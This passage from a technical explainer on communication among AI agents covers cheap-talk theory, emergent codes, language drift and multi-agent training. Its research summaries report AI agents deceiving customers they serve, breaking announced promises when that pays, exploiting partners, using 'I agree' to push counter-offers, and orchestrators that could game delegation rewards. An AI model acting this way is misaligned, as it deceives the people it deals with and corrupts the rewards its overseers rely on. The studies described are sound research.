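Commitment can help the sender as much as the receiver. At a bias of 0.1, the department's agent has an average loss of 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium. If it could bind itself in advance to report every number exactly, its loss would fall to 0.01 and the allocator's would fall from 0.031 to zero. The agent's freedom to exaggerate hurts it because the allocator expects exaggeration. Economists study this kind of commitment under the name Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender fixes a rule for its messages before it learns the facts. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) finds that commitment also makes the sender's best equilibrium easier to compute. A developer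 might make such a commitment possible by fixing an agent's reporting rule in code that the other party can inspect.

When claims can be verified, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to work from 1981. If the department's agent can attach a usage log that proves what the job needs, the allocator can treat a missing log as a sign that the job needs nothing. Any agent with a real need then does better by showing the log, so the allocator learns what the job needs even though the agent still wants more than that.

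Repeated interaction can give the agent a reason to be honest. Suppose the allocator believes exact numbers, learns after each round what the job needed, and ignores the agent forever once it catches a lie. At a bias of 0.1, one exaggeration gains the agent at most 0.01, but being ignored lowers its payoff by about 0.083 in every later round. The agent is therefore worse off lying if the chance of another round is above roughly 11%. This deterrent fails if the allocator never learns the truth. Cao and colleagues suspect that the lack of repetition partly explains why their selfish agents did not learn to communicate.

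Reputation extends this to agents whose partners change, provided those partners can recognise an agent and know its record. Cao and colleagues tested recognition alone by training one agent against a community of ten, with or without name tags. Recognition can help agents find partners to trust, but here it also helped selfish agents exploit others. In one setting with binding proposals and a single prosocial agent in the community, name tags raised the selfish agent's score against that agent from 0.81 to 0.96.

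Costs can also make a message informative. If the department had to pay to label a request urgent, its agent would use the label only when a small grant would hurt the job badly. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies how such spending, which benefits nobody directly, can expand the set of possible equilibria. A cost that falls only on lies can help even when it is small. According to *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003), the most informative equilibrium survives as the cost of misreporting approaches zero, while babbling generally does not.

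### Are language-model agents more honest than the theory assumes?

A language model learns from human text before it plays any game, so it starts with words that already have meanings and with habits of using them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in the sender's role of the Crawford–Sobel game and collected 39,569 messages. The models knew the number, the bias and the payoff rule. At biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the theory allows at most seven, four, three and two intervals, respectively.

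The models revealed far more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. The researchers scored messages from 0 (no information about the number) to 1 (full information). As the bias rose from 0.01 to 0.12, the models' average score fell from 0.96 to 0.82, while the equilibrium's score fell from 0.53 to 0.18. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which too often broke the required message format.

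The models usually stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver that knows the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. At a bias of 0.12, even a receiver that believed the inflated number would have a loss of only 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the theory's best equilibrium.

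The models behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or asked to be honest. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model. The other models almost never did. Some models can therefore play the strategic game, but only when prompted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also often reveal more than the theory predicts, and that senders trained by reinforcement learning reveal less as their bias grows. Training the models on the payoff might therefore make them less open.

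Models have been much less reliable about promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with groups of three to five players. In one game, players decide how many tokens to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Each model saw every player's public announcement, including one in its own name, and then chose its action privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two possible actions, they did so in more than 70% of the cases where they could gain by it.

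Some of these departures harmed no one. If several players have announced that they will volunteer for a task that needs only one, one of them can withdraw without hurting the group. Shi and colleagues also assigned the announcements to the models, so that every model had the same choices. They expect models that break assigned promises to break their own too, but the experiment did not test this, and models may be more likely to break a promise they did not make.

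The two experiments measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. A model can report a number openly and still abandon an announced plan when another action has a higher payoff. Neither experiment measured how far a language model trusts what another agent tells it. In the study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, so it corrected for the exaggeration. A language model in that role might instead trust a message too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, which economists call credulity.

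Honesty also depends on the model and its training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models that served customers for a company that would rather deny them something they were owed. It first verified that the model knew what the customer was owed, so that ignorance would not count as lying. The amount of deception varied substantially between model families and subject areas, and additional honesty training reduced it. The models were dealing with customers, so agents may behave differently with each other. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that the ability to lie improved with model size and reasoning, so more capable models are not necessarily safer.

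## How do agents learn a shared code from reward alone?

Unlike language models, agents that learn from scratch start with meaningless symbols. A symbol is useless until one agent sends it consistently and another acts on it. If agents develop a code during training because using it earns reward, that code is an example of emergent communication.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis set out the simplest version of the problem in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an action. Each state has one correct action, and both agents earn the same reward if the receiver chooses it.

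Suppose one of a warehouse's five aisles is blocked, and a robot that has seen the blockage can flash one of five lights. A perfect code gives each aisle its own light. The first aisle can have any of the five lights, the second any of the remaining four, and so on, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 perfect codes. They all work equally well, so the choice among them is a convention.

If two robots hold perfect codes picked at random, they agree on one aisle in five on average, because the receiver has a 1/5 chance of linking any light to the aisle the sender meant. Their codes match completely in one case in 120, and they agree on no aisle in 44 of the 120 cases.

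*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) simulates a simple way to learn a code. The sender has an urn for each state, starting with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, starting with one ball for each action. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal written on it, and the receiver draws its action from the urn for that signal. Both return their balls. If the action was correct, each also adds another ball of the same kind, which makes that choice more likely next time.

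*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) describes a proof that this rule almost certainly leads to a perfect code when there are two equally likely states. With more states, agents can get stuck. After a million rounds, about 10% of Barrett's runs had failed with three states, 22% with four and 59% with eight.

In one failed run with three states, the sender used two signals for state A and a single signal for both B and C. When the receiver got the shared signal, it guessed B 62% of the time and C 38%. The agents therefore succeeded every time in state A and half the time on average in B and C, or in two-thirds of rounds overall. Neither agent could do better by changing alone. For example, if the sender had started using one of A's signals for C, the receiver would still have guessed A.

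Agents fail less often when they have more signals than states. In the three-state game, one extra signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5%, and with two extra signals Barrett saw no failures in 200 runs. Penalties for failure can also help, depending on their size. When the agents removed a ball after each failure, the share of successful runs in the four-state game rose from 78% to 99%. In the eight-state game, the same penalty lowered the share from 41% to 19%, while a penalty half the size of the reward raised it to 89%. Rare states make learning harder because a separate signal for them adds little reward. When one of three states occurred 80% of the time, none of 100 runs found a perfect code.

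Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, avoids the problem by giving the sender one urn for each signal, filled with balls for states. The sender draws from the urns in a fixed order and sends the first signal whose ball matches the current state. A signal that already stands for one aisle rarely matches another, so two aisles seldom end up sharing a light. Shearer proves that agents using this rule reach a perfect code with probability one, for any number of states and any mix of common and rare ones. But separate runs often settle on different codes, so an agent may not understand a partner from another run.

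Agents that communicate perfectly may have learned only a list of whole messages and their meanings. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that standard learners coordinate without retaining the information in the parts of a message. For example, two agents could learn one two-part message for "red crate" and another for "red barrel" without learning that the part the messages share means "red".

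### Training neural networks to send messages

Keeping an urn for every state is impractical when agents see images and act over many steps. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) used neural networks instead and compared two ways of training them. The agents shared one reward, each saw only part of the situation, and they could send each other only one or a few bits at a time.

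#### RIAL: messages as actions

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message like any other action. Each agent's network estimates the total reward that will follow each physical action and each possible message. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, but 5% of the time it chooses at random to keep exploring. Its partner receives the message at the next step. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that followed.

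A sender trained on reward alone learns only whether reward followed a message, and a useful message earns nothing until the receiver interprets it correctly. Foerster and colleagues give an example of how learning can stall. The sender sees one bit and the receiver sees another, and the correct action depends on whether the bits are equal. The pair earns 1 for the correct action and loses 1 for the wrong one. Before the agents have a code, a gain is as likely as a loss after every message and every action. The estimated value of each is therefore zero on average, and neither agent has a reason to prefer one over another.

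#### DIAL: feedback through the channel

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training, so that the two networks form one larger network. Training then works as follows:

1. The sender produces a message in the form of a real number, such as 0.8.
2. The receiver uses the number to estimate the reward its actions will bring, and the training algorithm measures the error in that estimate.
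3. The algorithm calculates how the error would change if the number were slightly higher or lower. This rate of change is the gradient.
4. The algorithm passes the gradient back through the channel and adjusts the sender's weights so that its next message in that situation reduces the receiver's error.

The sender thus learns which way to change its message. In the two-bit example, the gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the updates no longer cancel out.

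After training, the channel carries only bits, so the agents have to learn numbers that survive rounding. DIAL handles the raw number *m* differently in the two phases:

*message in training = logistic(m + random noise)*

*message in use = 1 if m is above zero, otherwise 0*

The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the noise level Foerster and colleagues used in most experiments, a standard deviation of 2, noise makes a raw message of 0.5 negative about 40% of the time, but a raw message of 6 only about 0.1% of the time. The sender therefore learns to use large positive and negative numbers, which the function maps close to 1 and 0, so rounding the outputs later loses little. Without noise, the outputs stayed near the middle of the range. The researchers found that noise was essential for successful training.

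#### What the agents learned

One test was a version of a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner can set the switch and can also announce that everyone has now visited the room. The group earns 1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong.

With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found the best strategy within 5,000 attempts, whether or not the agents shared weights. DIAL with shared weights was the fastest. Its code let a prisoner who entered after the second day tell from the switch whether one or two others had been there before him. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights again did best, while RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents without a channel.

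In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. They could exchange one bit at each of four steps and earned reward only at the end. Four bits allow 16 combinations, enough for ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn the task.

These were small games. DIAL is also a form of centralised training, so it does not suit companies that keep their agents' weights private.

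### Messages designed by a language model

Since 2016, researchers have developed many other ways to train messages, such as letting each agent learn how much weight to give to each message it receives. These methods do not always help. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several of them on SMACv2, a set of battles from the computer game StarCraft II whose line-ups and starting positions change every time. The table gives the percentage of battles won with each of the game's three factions:

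| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, without messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| FullComm, in which agents share all their observations | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| TarMAC, in which agents learn which messages to weight most | 29.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| MAIC, in which messages influence teammates' choices directly | 63.8 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| LMAC, in which a language model designs the messages | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

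Agents using FullComm or TarMAC did far worse than agents that sent no messages. Bae and colleagues argue that existing methods often send redundant information and leave out what agents need to work out the full situation.

In LMAC, a language model designs the shared code before the agents learn from reward. It receives a description of the task and of everything the agents can observe, and writes a program that turns observations into messages. A separate neural network then tests how well the full situation can be reconstructed from each agent's information, with and without the messages. The language model uses the results to revise the program twice, first to fill gaps in what can be reconstructed and then to help agents that still have less information than the others. The agents learn how to act on the messages, through reinforcement learning, only after these revisions. The language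 model is not used during the battles.

In one task, ten units must attack an enemy together, but only a scout can reliably see it. The first program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, but some units didn't know where the scout was. The first revision added clues to the scout's position, and the second added a fixed reference point and identity numbers for the units. Across four tasks that depend heavily on communication, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the first program to 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after two. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the gain came from better messages.

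The comparison with other methods is less certain. Bae and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and reported LMAC's results with the accuracy threshold that worked best. On SMACv2, LMAC led MAIC by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, and results varied by several points between training runs.

### Are the agents using the code?

Agents may send informative messages that no other agent uses. Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling, in which a message is related to what the sender has seen or will do, from positive listening, in which the message changes what the receiver does. Communication requires both, but most of the measures they surveyed detect only signalling.

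One such measure, speaker consistency, calculates how much a message reduces uncertainty about the sender's next action:

*speaker consistency = sum over all pairs of message and action of p(message, action) × log[p(message, action) ÷ (p(message) × p(action))]*

The mutual information between messages and actions is zero if they are unrelated. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the message always reveals which of two equally likely actions will follow.

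Lowe and colleagues trained agents to play games with two actions per player and payoffs that changed every round. The agents scored 0.20, which looked like evidence of communication. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. These agents also scored 0.20, although they could not have communicated.

Each agent computed its action and its message from the same internal layers. During training, those layers came to separate situations that called for different actions, so the messages also differed between those situations. They differed even when the researchers never trained the part of the network that chose the messages. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.03.

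To test whether the receiver was listening, the researchers tried each possible message in turn, kept everything else the receiver saw fixed, and measured how its action probabilities changed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. Changing the message made almost no difference in 89% of games with two actions per player and in 99.9% of games with eight.

A test that checks only which of the receiver's actions tend to follow each message can also mislead. Suppose a robot always announces truthfully whether it will go left or right, and its partner should go the same way in half the rounds and the opposite way in the other half. A partner that responds perfectly will still go left equally often after either message, so the test will show no influence.

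Switching off the channel after training is also an unreliable test, because neural networks often handle unfamiliar input badly. The agents may do worse even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is better to train some agents with a channel and others without one. If those with a channel earn more reward, they are using it. If they don't, they may still be communicating, because the agents without a channel may have found a convention that works equally well.

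### Do the symbols mean what people expect?

Agents can communicate successfully using symbols that don't mean what people expect. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a signalling game in which two agents saw the same two photographs, each showing a different kind of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knew which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 symbols. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the receiver picked the target. People playing this game might name the object, and the researchers tested whether the agents' symbols stood for similar concepts.

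One study measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's internal representations and in the receiver's, then correlated the two sets of similarity scores. It also compared each agent's scores with those for its input, which came from a network already trained to recognise objects. In successful runs, the agents' scores had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input's.

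Two photographs of avocados, for example, had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94. In runs where the agents failed to communicate, their representations stayed closer to the input, with correlations of 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. Only four of 100 runs failed, so this comparison is weak.

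Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects to name. The receiver still picked the target 95% of the time. Swapping which noise image was the target changed the sender's most likely symbol for more than 99% of the pairs. The sender therefore seemed to use symbols to compare the two inputs, much as a person can pick out an object by calling it "the brighter one" without saying what it is.

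In a harder version of the game, the agents saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, so that details of a single photograph would be less useful. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The successful agents' representations still matched each other far better than they matched the input, and agents trained on this version picked the right noise pattern 87% of the time.

Both versions used a fixed image-recognition network. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such experiments can show how a code relates to the input, but not how agents' visual perception and their code shape each other. These experiments do show that agents can agree closely with each other without sharing people's concepts. Someone who saw agents send a symbol several times for photographs of dogs could wrongly conclude that it meant "dog".

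### Language drift and the 2017 negotiation bots

Agents that start with a human language can move away from it when training rewards only success at a task. This is called language drift. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017; this Lewis is not the philosopher) describes the best-known case, which involved negotiating agents at Facebook.

Two agents had to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value to each agent, and neither knew the other's values. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then used reinforcement learning to improve an agent's results in negotiations with another model.

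When the researchers trained both models at once, the models' language diverged from human usage. Reward depended only on the deal, so odd phrases did not reduce it as long as both models adapted to them. The researchers therefore kept one model fixed after it had learned to imitate people and trained only the other. They also added one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

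Several weeks after the paper appeared in June 2017, newspapers printed a garbled exchange that is not in it, including the phrase "balls have zero to me to me to me". On 31 July, the *Independent* said in a headline that Facebook's robots had been shut down after talking in a language only they understood. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said the agents had drifted from English because they earned no reward for sticking to it. Repeating "the" five times, for example, could come to mean that an agent wanted five copies of an item.

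The agents' language had become hard for people to follow, as the newspapers reported, but nothing in the paper suggests an emergency or that the agents were trying to hide anything. The researchers changed the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people.

### Keeping a code close to human language

The changes only partly worked. After reinforcement learning, the agent's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the rise means that the agent's language had moved further from the human examples. Lewis and colleagues caution that the increase could reflect different bargaining choices as well as worse English.

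Another method leaves the imitation model's weights unchanged. Before each reply, the model writes ten candidates and simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each one. The agent sends the candidate with the highest average reward. Every reply therefore comes from a model trained only on human examples, but the agent must simulate 50 continuations each time it speaks.

The researchers tested each kind of agent against the imitation model and against people. Scores are out of 10 and count a failure to agree as zero:

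| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Simulated conversations | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning greatly raised the agent's score against the imitation model but slightly lowered it against people. The fixed partner kept the language recognisable but also taught the agent tactics that worked mainly on that partner. For example, agents trained or guided by reward often repeated the same demand, and people were more likely than the imitation model to walk away.

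Agents can also learn to use familiar words in a new way. The agents that combined both methods sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human examples, such words usually came near the end of a negotiation, and the other side rarely kept bargaining afterwards. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to use these words to get an offer accepted. Their human partners found this frustrating, and a check for grammatical English would not have caught it.

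Developers of language models often limit drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. A stronger penalty limits drift more but can also prevent useful changes. Like imitation training, the penalty makes unusual wording less likely but doesn't guarantee that words keep their meanings.

Another approach is to take the messages from a language model. Bae and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Li and colleagues in which agents learn to mimic conversations between language models. According to Bae and colleagues, the method requires language models to interact with the environment at every step, which can be expensive, and it works best when the environment can be described in text.

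LMAC mostly avoids that problem because the language model writes the agents' communication program in advance. Engineers can read the program to see what each message contains, such as the enemy's position. The language model needs a description of what the agents observe, but in two tasks a short summary worked almost as well as a detailed one. Agents that see only raw images would first need another system to identify and locate the objects.

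## How are language-model agents trained to work as a team?

Language models already share a human language, so a team of them doesn't have to invent a code from meaningless symbols, but each agent still has to work out what information the others need. Developers train models mostly to answer a person, who can ask a follow-up question. A subagent on a software project has to share information before anyone asks for it. For example, if it renames a database column, it has to tell the agent writing the reports the new name, while leaving out the forty other changes it made that hour that nobody needs to hear about.

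Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models over Networks*, trace the difficulty to the fact that models learn in isolation and never take part in real exchanges among several parties. Developers can assign roles in a prompt, but the agents then improvise. They often repeat themselves without reaching agreement, or do worse with each further round. There are four main ways to build a team:

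| Design | What learns | What makes a message count as good |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Nothing, though developers may rewrite the instructions | The developers' judgment |
| Imitation of good transcripts | Each agent, from recorded runs | It appeared in a run that went well |
| Joint reinforcement learning | All the agents, at the same time | The team's score was above average |
| Orchestrator training | Only the orchestrator | The task succeeded after the orchestrator delegated it |

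To train by imitation, developers run a prompted team many times, keep the transcripts that ended well, and train each agent to reproduce the messages it wrote in them. But a run can succeed despite a useless message, and the agent then learns to reproduce that message too. MALT, a method from 2024, samples several outputs for each role and continues the run from each one to the end of the task. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that MALT then uses these continuations to label each role's outputs, and trains on the labels. Because the training uses recorded runs, an agent doesn't practise with other agents that are also changing.

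Joint reinforcement learning gives agents practice working together. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Park and others in which an agent trained with a fixed partner learned to act independently, and cooperation emerged only when all the agents trained at once.

### The group-relative method

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended a method for training single models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to teams. Their version, MAGRPO, treats the team as a Dec-POMDP in which each action is a complete response. The number of possible responses is so large that a critic covering all the agents would scale badly, so MAGRPO compares the team's attempts with one another:

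1. The training program picks a task and gives each agent its own prompt.
2. Each agent writes several responses. The program combines the agents' first responses into one joint attempt, their second responses into another, and so on.
3. A reward program gives each joint attempt a single score. If the task has several turns, the agents receive feedback and write again, and an attempt's return is its total score from that turn onwards.
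4. The training program subtracts the group's average return from each attempt's return. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
5. It adjusts each agent's weights to make that agent's responses more probable if they belonged to above-average attempts, and less probable if they belonged to below-average ones.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

*advantage of an attempt = its return − average return of the group*

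*quantity to maximise for each agent = average over attempts of [advantage × log probability of the agent's own response]*

This is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline.

Suppose two agents make four joint attempts at writing a program, and the attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Liu and colleagues use these values directly. Standard GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.5, which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four attempts had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the agents would have learned nothing from the task.

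Both agents receive the same four numbers, even if one of them contributed nothing. Suppose one agent writes a helper function that the other agent's main function never calls. The helper agent's first and fourth responses still become more probable, and its second and third less probable. Over many tasks these adjustments cancel out on average, because the score doesn't depend on what the helper agent wrote. But they add noise, and nothing pushes the agent towards writing something useful.

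### What joint training achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on this kind of divided programming, using two agents with 3 billion weights each. The agents did not exchange messages. They earned rewards at four levels, in this order: defining both functions, writing valid syntax, passing tests, and writing a main function that made proper use of the helper. An attempt earned points at a level only if it had met the requirements of the earlier ones. The last reward gives the pair a reason not to ignore the helper agent.

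The table shows the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set that the researchers put together from problems that divide well:

| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 7 billion weights | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after training on the task | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two prompted agents writing in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
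| Two prompted agents, the second reading the first's code | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two prompted agents revising after one exchange | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Letting prompted agents discuss their work did not help. Both agents revised their code at the same time, each to fit the other's previous draft, so the new versions could be incompatible. The corridor robots would have the same problem if both moved to the same side.

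The trained pair scored 19 points higher on HumanEval and 31 points higher on CoopHumanEval than prompted agents that also wrote in parallel. Since the agents could not talk, the gain must come from better code and a better convention, in which the main agent learns what to expect of the helper. In some cases, the helper function did the core work and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. In others, the main agent divided up the problem and left a part to the helper.

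The results are closer when the pairs are compared with a single larger model. The one-turn pair did slightly worse than the larger model on HumanEval and better on CoopHumanEval, whose problems the researchers had chosen for cooperation. The multi-turn pair did best on both, but a program checked its first attempt and reported the errors, while the single model wrote its function in a single attempt. The pair also took 2.5 to 2.7 seconds per problem, compared with about 1.5 for the single model.

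The same method appears to work even better on writing. Two agents with 1.7 billion weights each summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. After training they earned 94.5% of the possible reward, while a single model with 4 billion weights earned 36.7%. The reward depended on the lengths of the two summaries, how much vocabulary they shared, and how many transition words they used. None of these measures compares a summary with the post, so two false summaries with the right lengths and wording could have scored just as well. The result shows that the agents learned to earn the reward together, but it is little evidence that they informed the reader.

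### Working out who contributed

To estimate what one agent added, a developer can replace its message with a default and score the attempt again:

*contribution = score with the agent's message − score with the default message*

In the four-attempt example, the default could be an empty helper function. The main function never calls the helper, so the scores stay at 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the helper agent's contribution is zero every time. If the developer instead replaces the main function with an empty one, all four attempts fail, and the main agent's contributions are 1, 0, 0 and 1. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) places COMA in the same family. However, COMA averages over every action the agent could have taken, which is impossible when the action is a whole message.

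The calculation gets harder when one agent reads what another has written, because the developer has to rerun every later agent. The choice of default also starts to matter. A solver that has always received a plan may fail when the plan is blank just because it has never seen a blank one, and the planner would then get credit for a problem the solver could have handled alone. Chen and colleagues prove that deleting a message in this way can shift the estimate by an amount that more reruns do not reduce. The shift is the same for every message the planner might have sent, so it doesn't affect which plan looks best, but it does distort comparisons between the planner and the solver.

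Their method, C3, avoids an artificial default by comparing a message with others that the same agent might have sent. It returns to the point where the agent wrote, samples alternatives from the agent's own policy, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. Suppose a planner writes two plans for a mathematics problem and a solver attempts each plan four times. Plan A leads to three correct answers and plan B to one:

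| | Results of four attempts | Average | Credit for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Plan B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

The solver's credit for each attempt is its score minus the average score of the other three attempts at the same plan. A correct answer from plan A earns 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33, because two of the other three attempts were also correct, while the correct answer from plan B earns +1 because the other three failed. A single team score would have rewarded plan B for that lucky run.

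Chen and colleagues used this method, C3, to train a planner and a solver based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the trained pair got 82.8% right, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for a method with a central critic. All three methods used eight runs per training problem. C3 also required less generated text, because it used ten messages per problem (two plans and eight solutions) instead of the sixteen needed for eight separate runs of the pair.

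C3's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On two easier sets, it scored within 0.2 points of MAGRPO. These tests limited each response to 512 tokens. When the researchers trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens and used a partly different set of tests, C3 improved on the untrained pair by only 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the central critic. They trained only one model per method in this comparison.

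C3 also has trouble with long chains of agents. To test its reliability, the researchers split the reruns in half and measured how closely the two halves agreed when ranking the first agent's alternatives. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the longest chain, the first agent's choice of message made hardly any difference to the final answer, so there was little for any method to detect. The reruns are also exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. For example, restoring the text of a conversation doesn't undo an email that an agent has already sent to a customer.

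Developers who don't want to change the weights can use the same idea to choose prompts. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a method that replays a situation with and without an agent's query for information, accounts for the query's cost, and uses the result to select the next prompt.

### Training a particular communication skill

It is hard to tell from a team's score which communication habits were at fault. Stengel-Eskin, in the talk *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* (2026), proposes training each habit separately through games between a speaker and a listener. The talk covers three skills: expressing calibrated confidence, responding well to both good and bad persuasion, and giving faithful reasoning. Researchers often run the games on smaller models and use the results to train larger ones.

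A speaker is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A simple game shows how reward could teach this. The speaker answers a question, and the listener sees only the answer and how sure the speaker sounds. The pair gains 1 if the listener accepts a correct answer, loses 1 if it accepts a wrong one, and gets nothing if it rejects the answer. If the listener accepts only confident answers, and *p* is the probability that the speaker is right, then sounding sure earns on average:

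*p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1*

The speaker therefore does best to sound sure only when *p* is above 50%. If a wrong answer reduced the reward by 3 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 75%. The speaker has a reason to follow this rule because the two agents share the reward. If it gained from every accepted answer, even the wrong ones, it would have a reason to sound sure all the time, and the listener could learn nothing from its confidence.

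A persuasion game has to include partners that are right as well as partners that are wrong. A listener trained only with misleading partners could earn full reward by never changing its mind, which would make it a poor teammate. When half the arguments are good and half are bad, always resisting and always giving way each succeed half the time, so the listener has to judge the arguments to do better.

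Faithful reasoning is harder to reward because it has to describe what led to the answer. A listener could see only the reasoning and try to work out the speaker's answer. This would teach the speaker to give reasons that support its answer, but the speaker might have reached that answer some other way and written the reasons afterwards.

### Training an orchestrator

An orchestrator has to decide whether to delegate and to whom. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), when an orchestrator creates a subagent, it sets the subagent's role, model, tools, and context or instructions. It can get any of these wrong. For example, a subagent with perfect instructions will still fail if it has no tool for opening the files it needs.

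The most detailed public account from a developer is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey of the field, found no other industrial system in its collection whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The survey also notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

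The Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents' weights fixed. The orchestrator treats a subagent's report like any other observation, such as the result of a web search. This setup avoids having to divide credit among the subagents. Training begins with small subagents to save computation and switches to larger ones later.

Freezing the subagents seems to conflict with the finding that an agent trained with fixed partners learns to work alone. In fact the Kimi Team met that very problem, which it calls serial collapse: the orchestrator stopped delegating and did everything itself. The remedy was to pay it for delegating:

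*reward = λ₁ × bonus for launching subagents + λ₂ × rate at which subagents finish + quality of the result*

The first term rewards the orchestrator for launching subagents, but the orchestrator can collect that reward by launching many of them with nothing sensible to do. The second term therefore rewards assignments that the subagents complete. The orchestrator could exploit this too by giving out trivial jobs, so the researchers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, until the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

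The team also limits the orchestrator's time, measured in critical steps. Each stage of a task counts as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps reduces the count to 16, although the total work is still 53 steps. The training tasks are too long for one agent to finish within its limits, but the prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

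The trained orchestrator scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the team reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. On a test that Moonshot designed around tasks that suit parallel work, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

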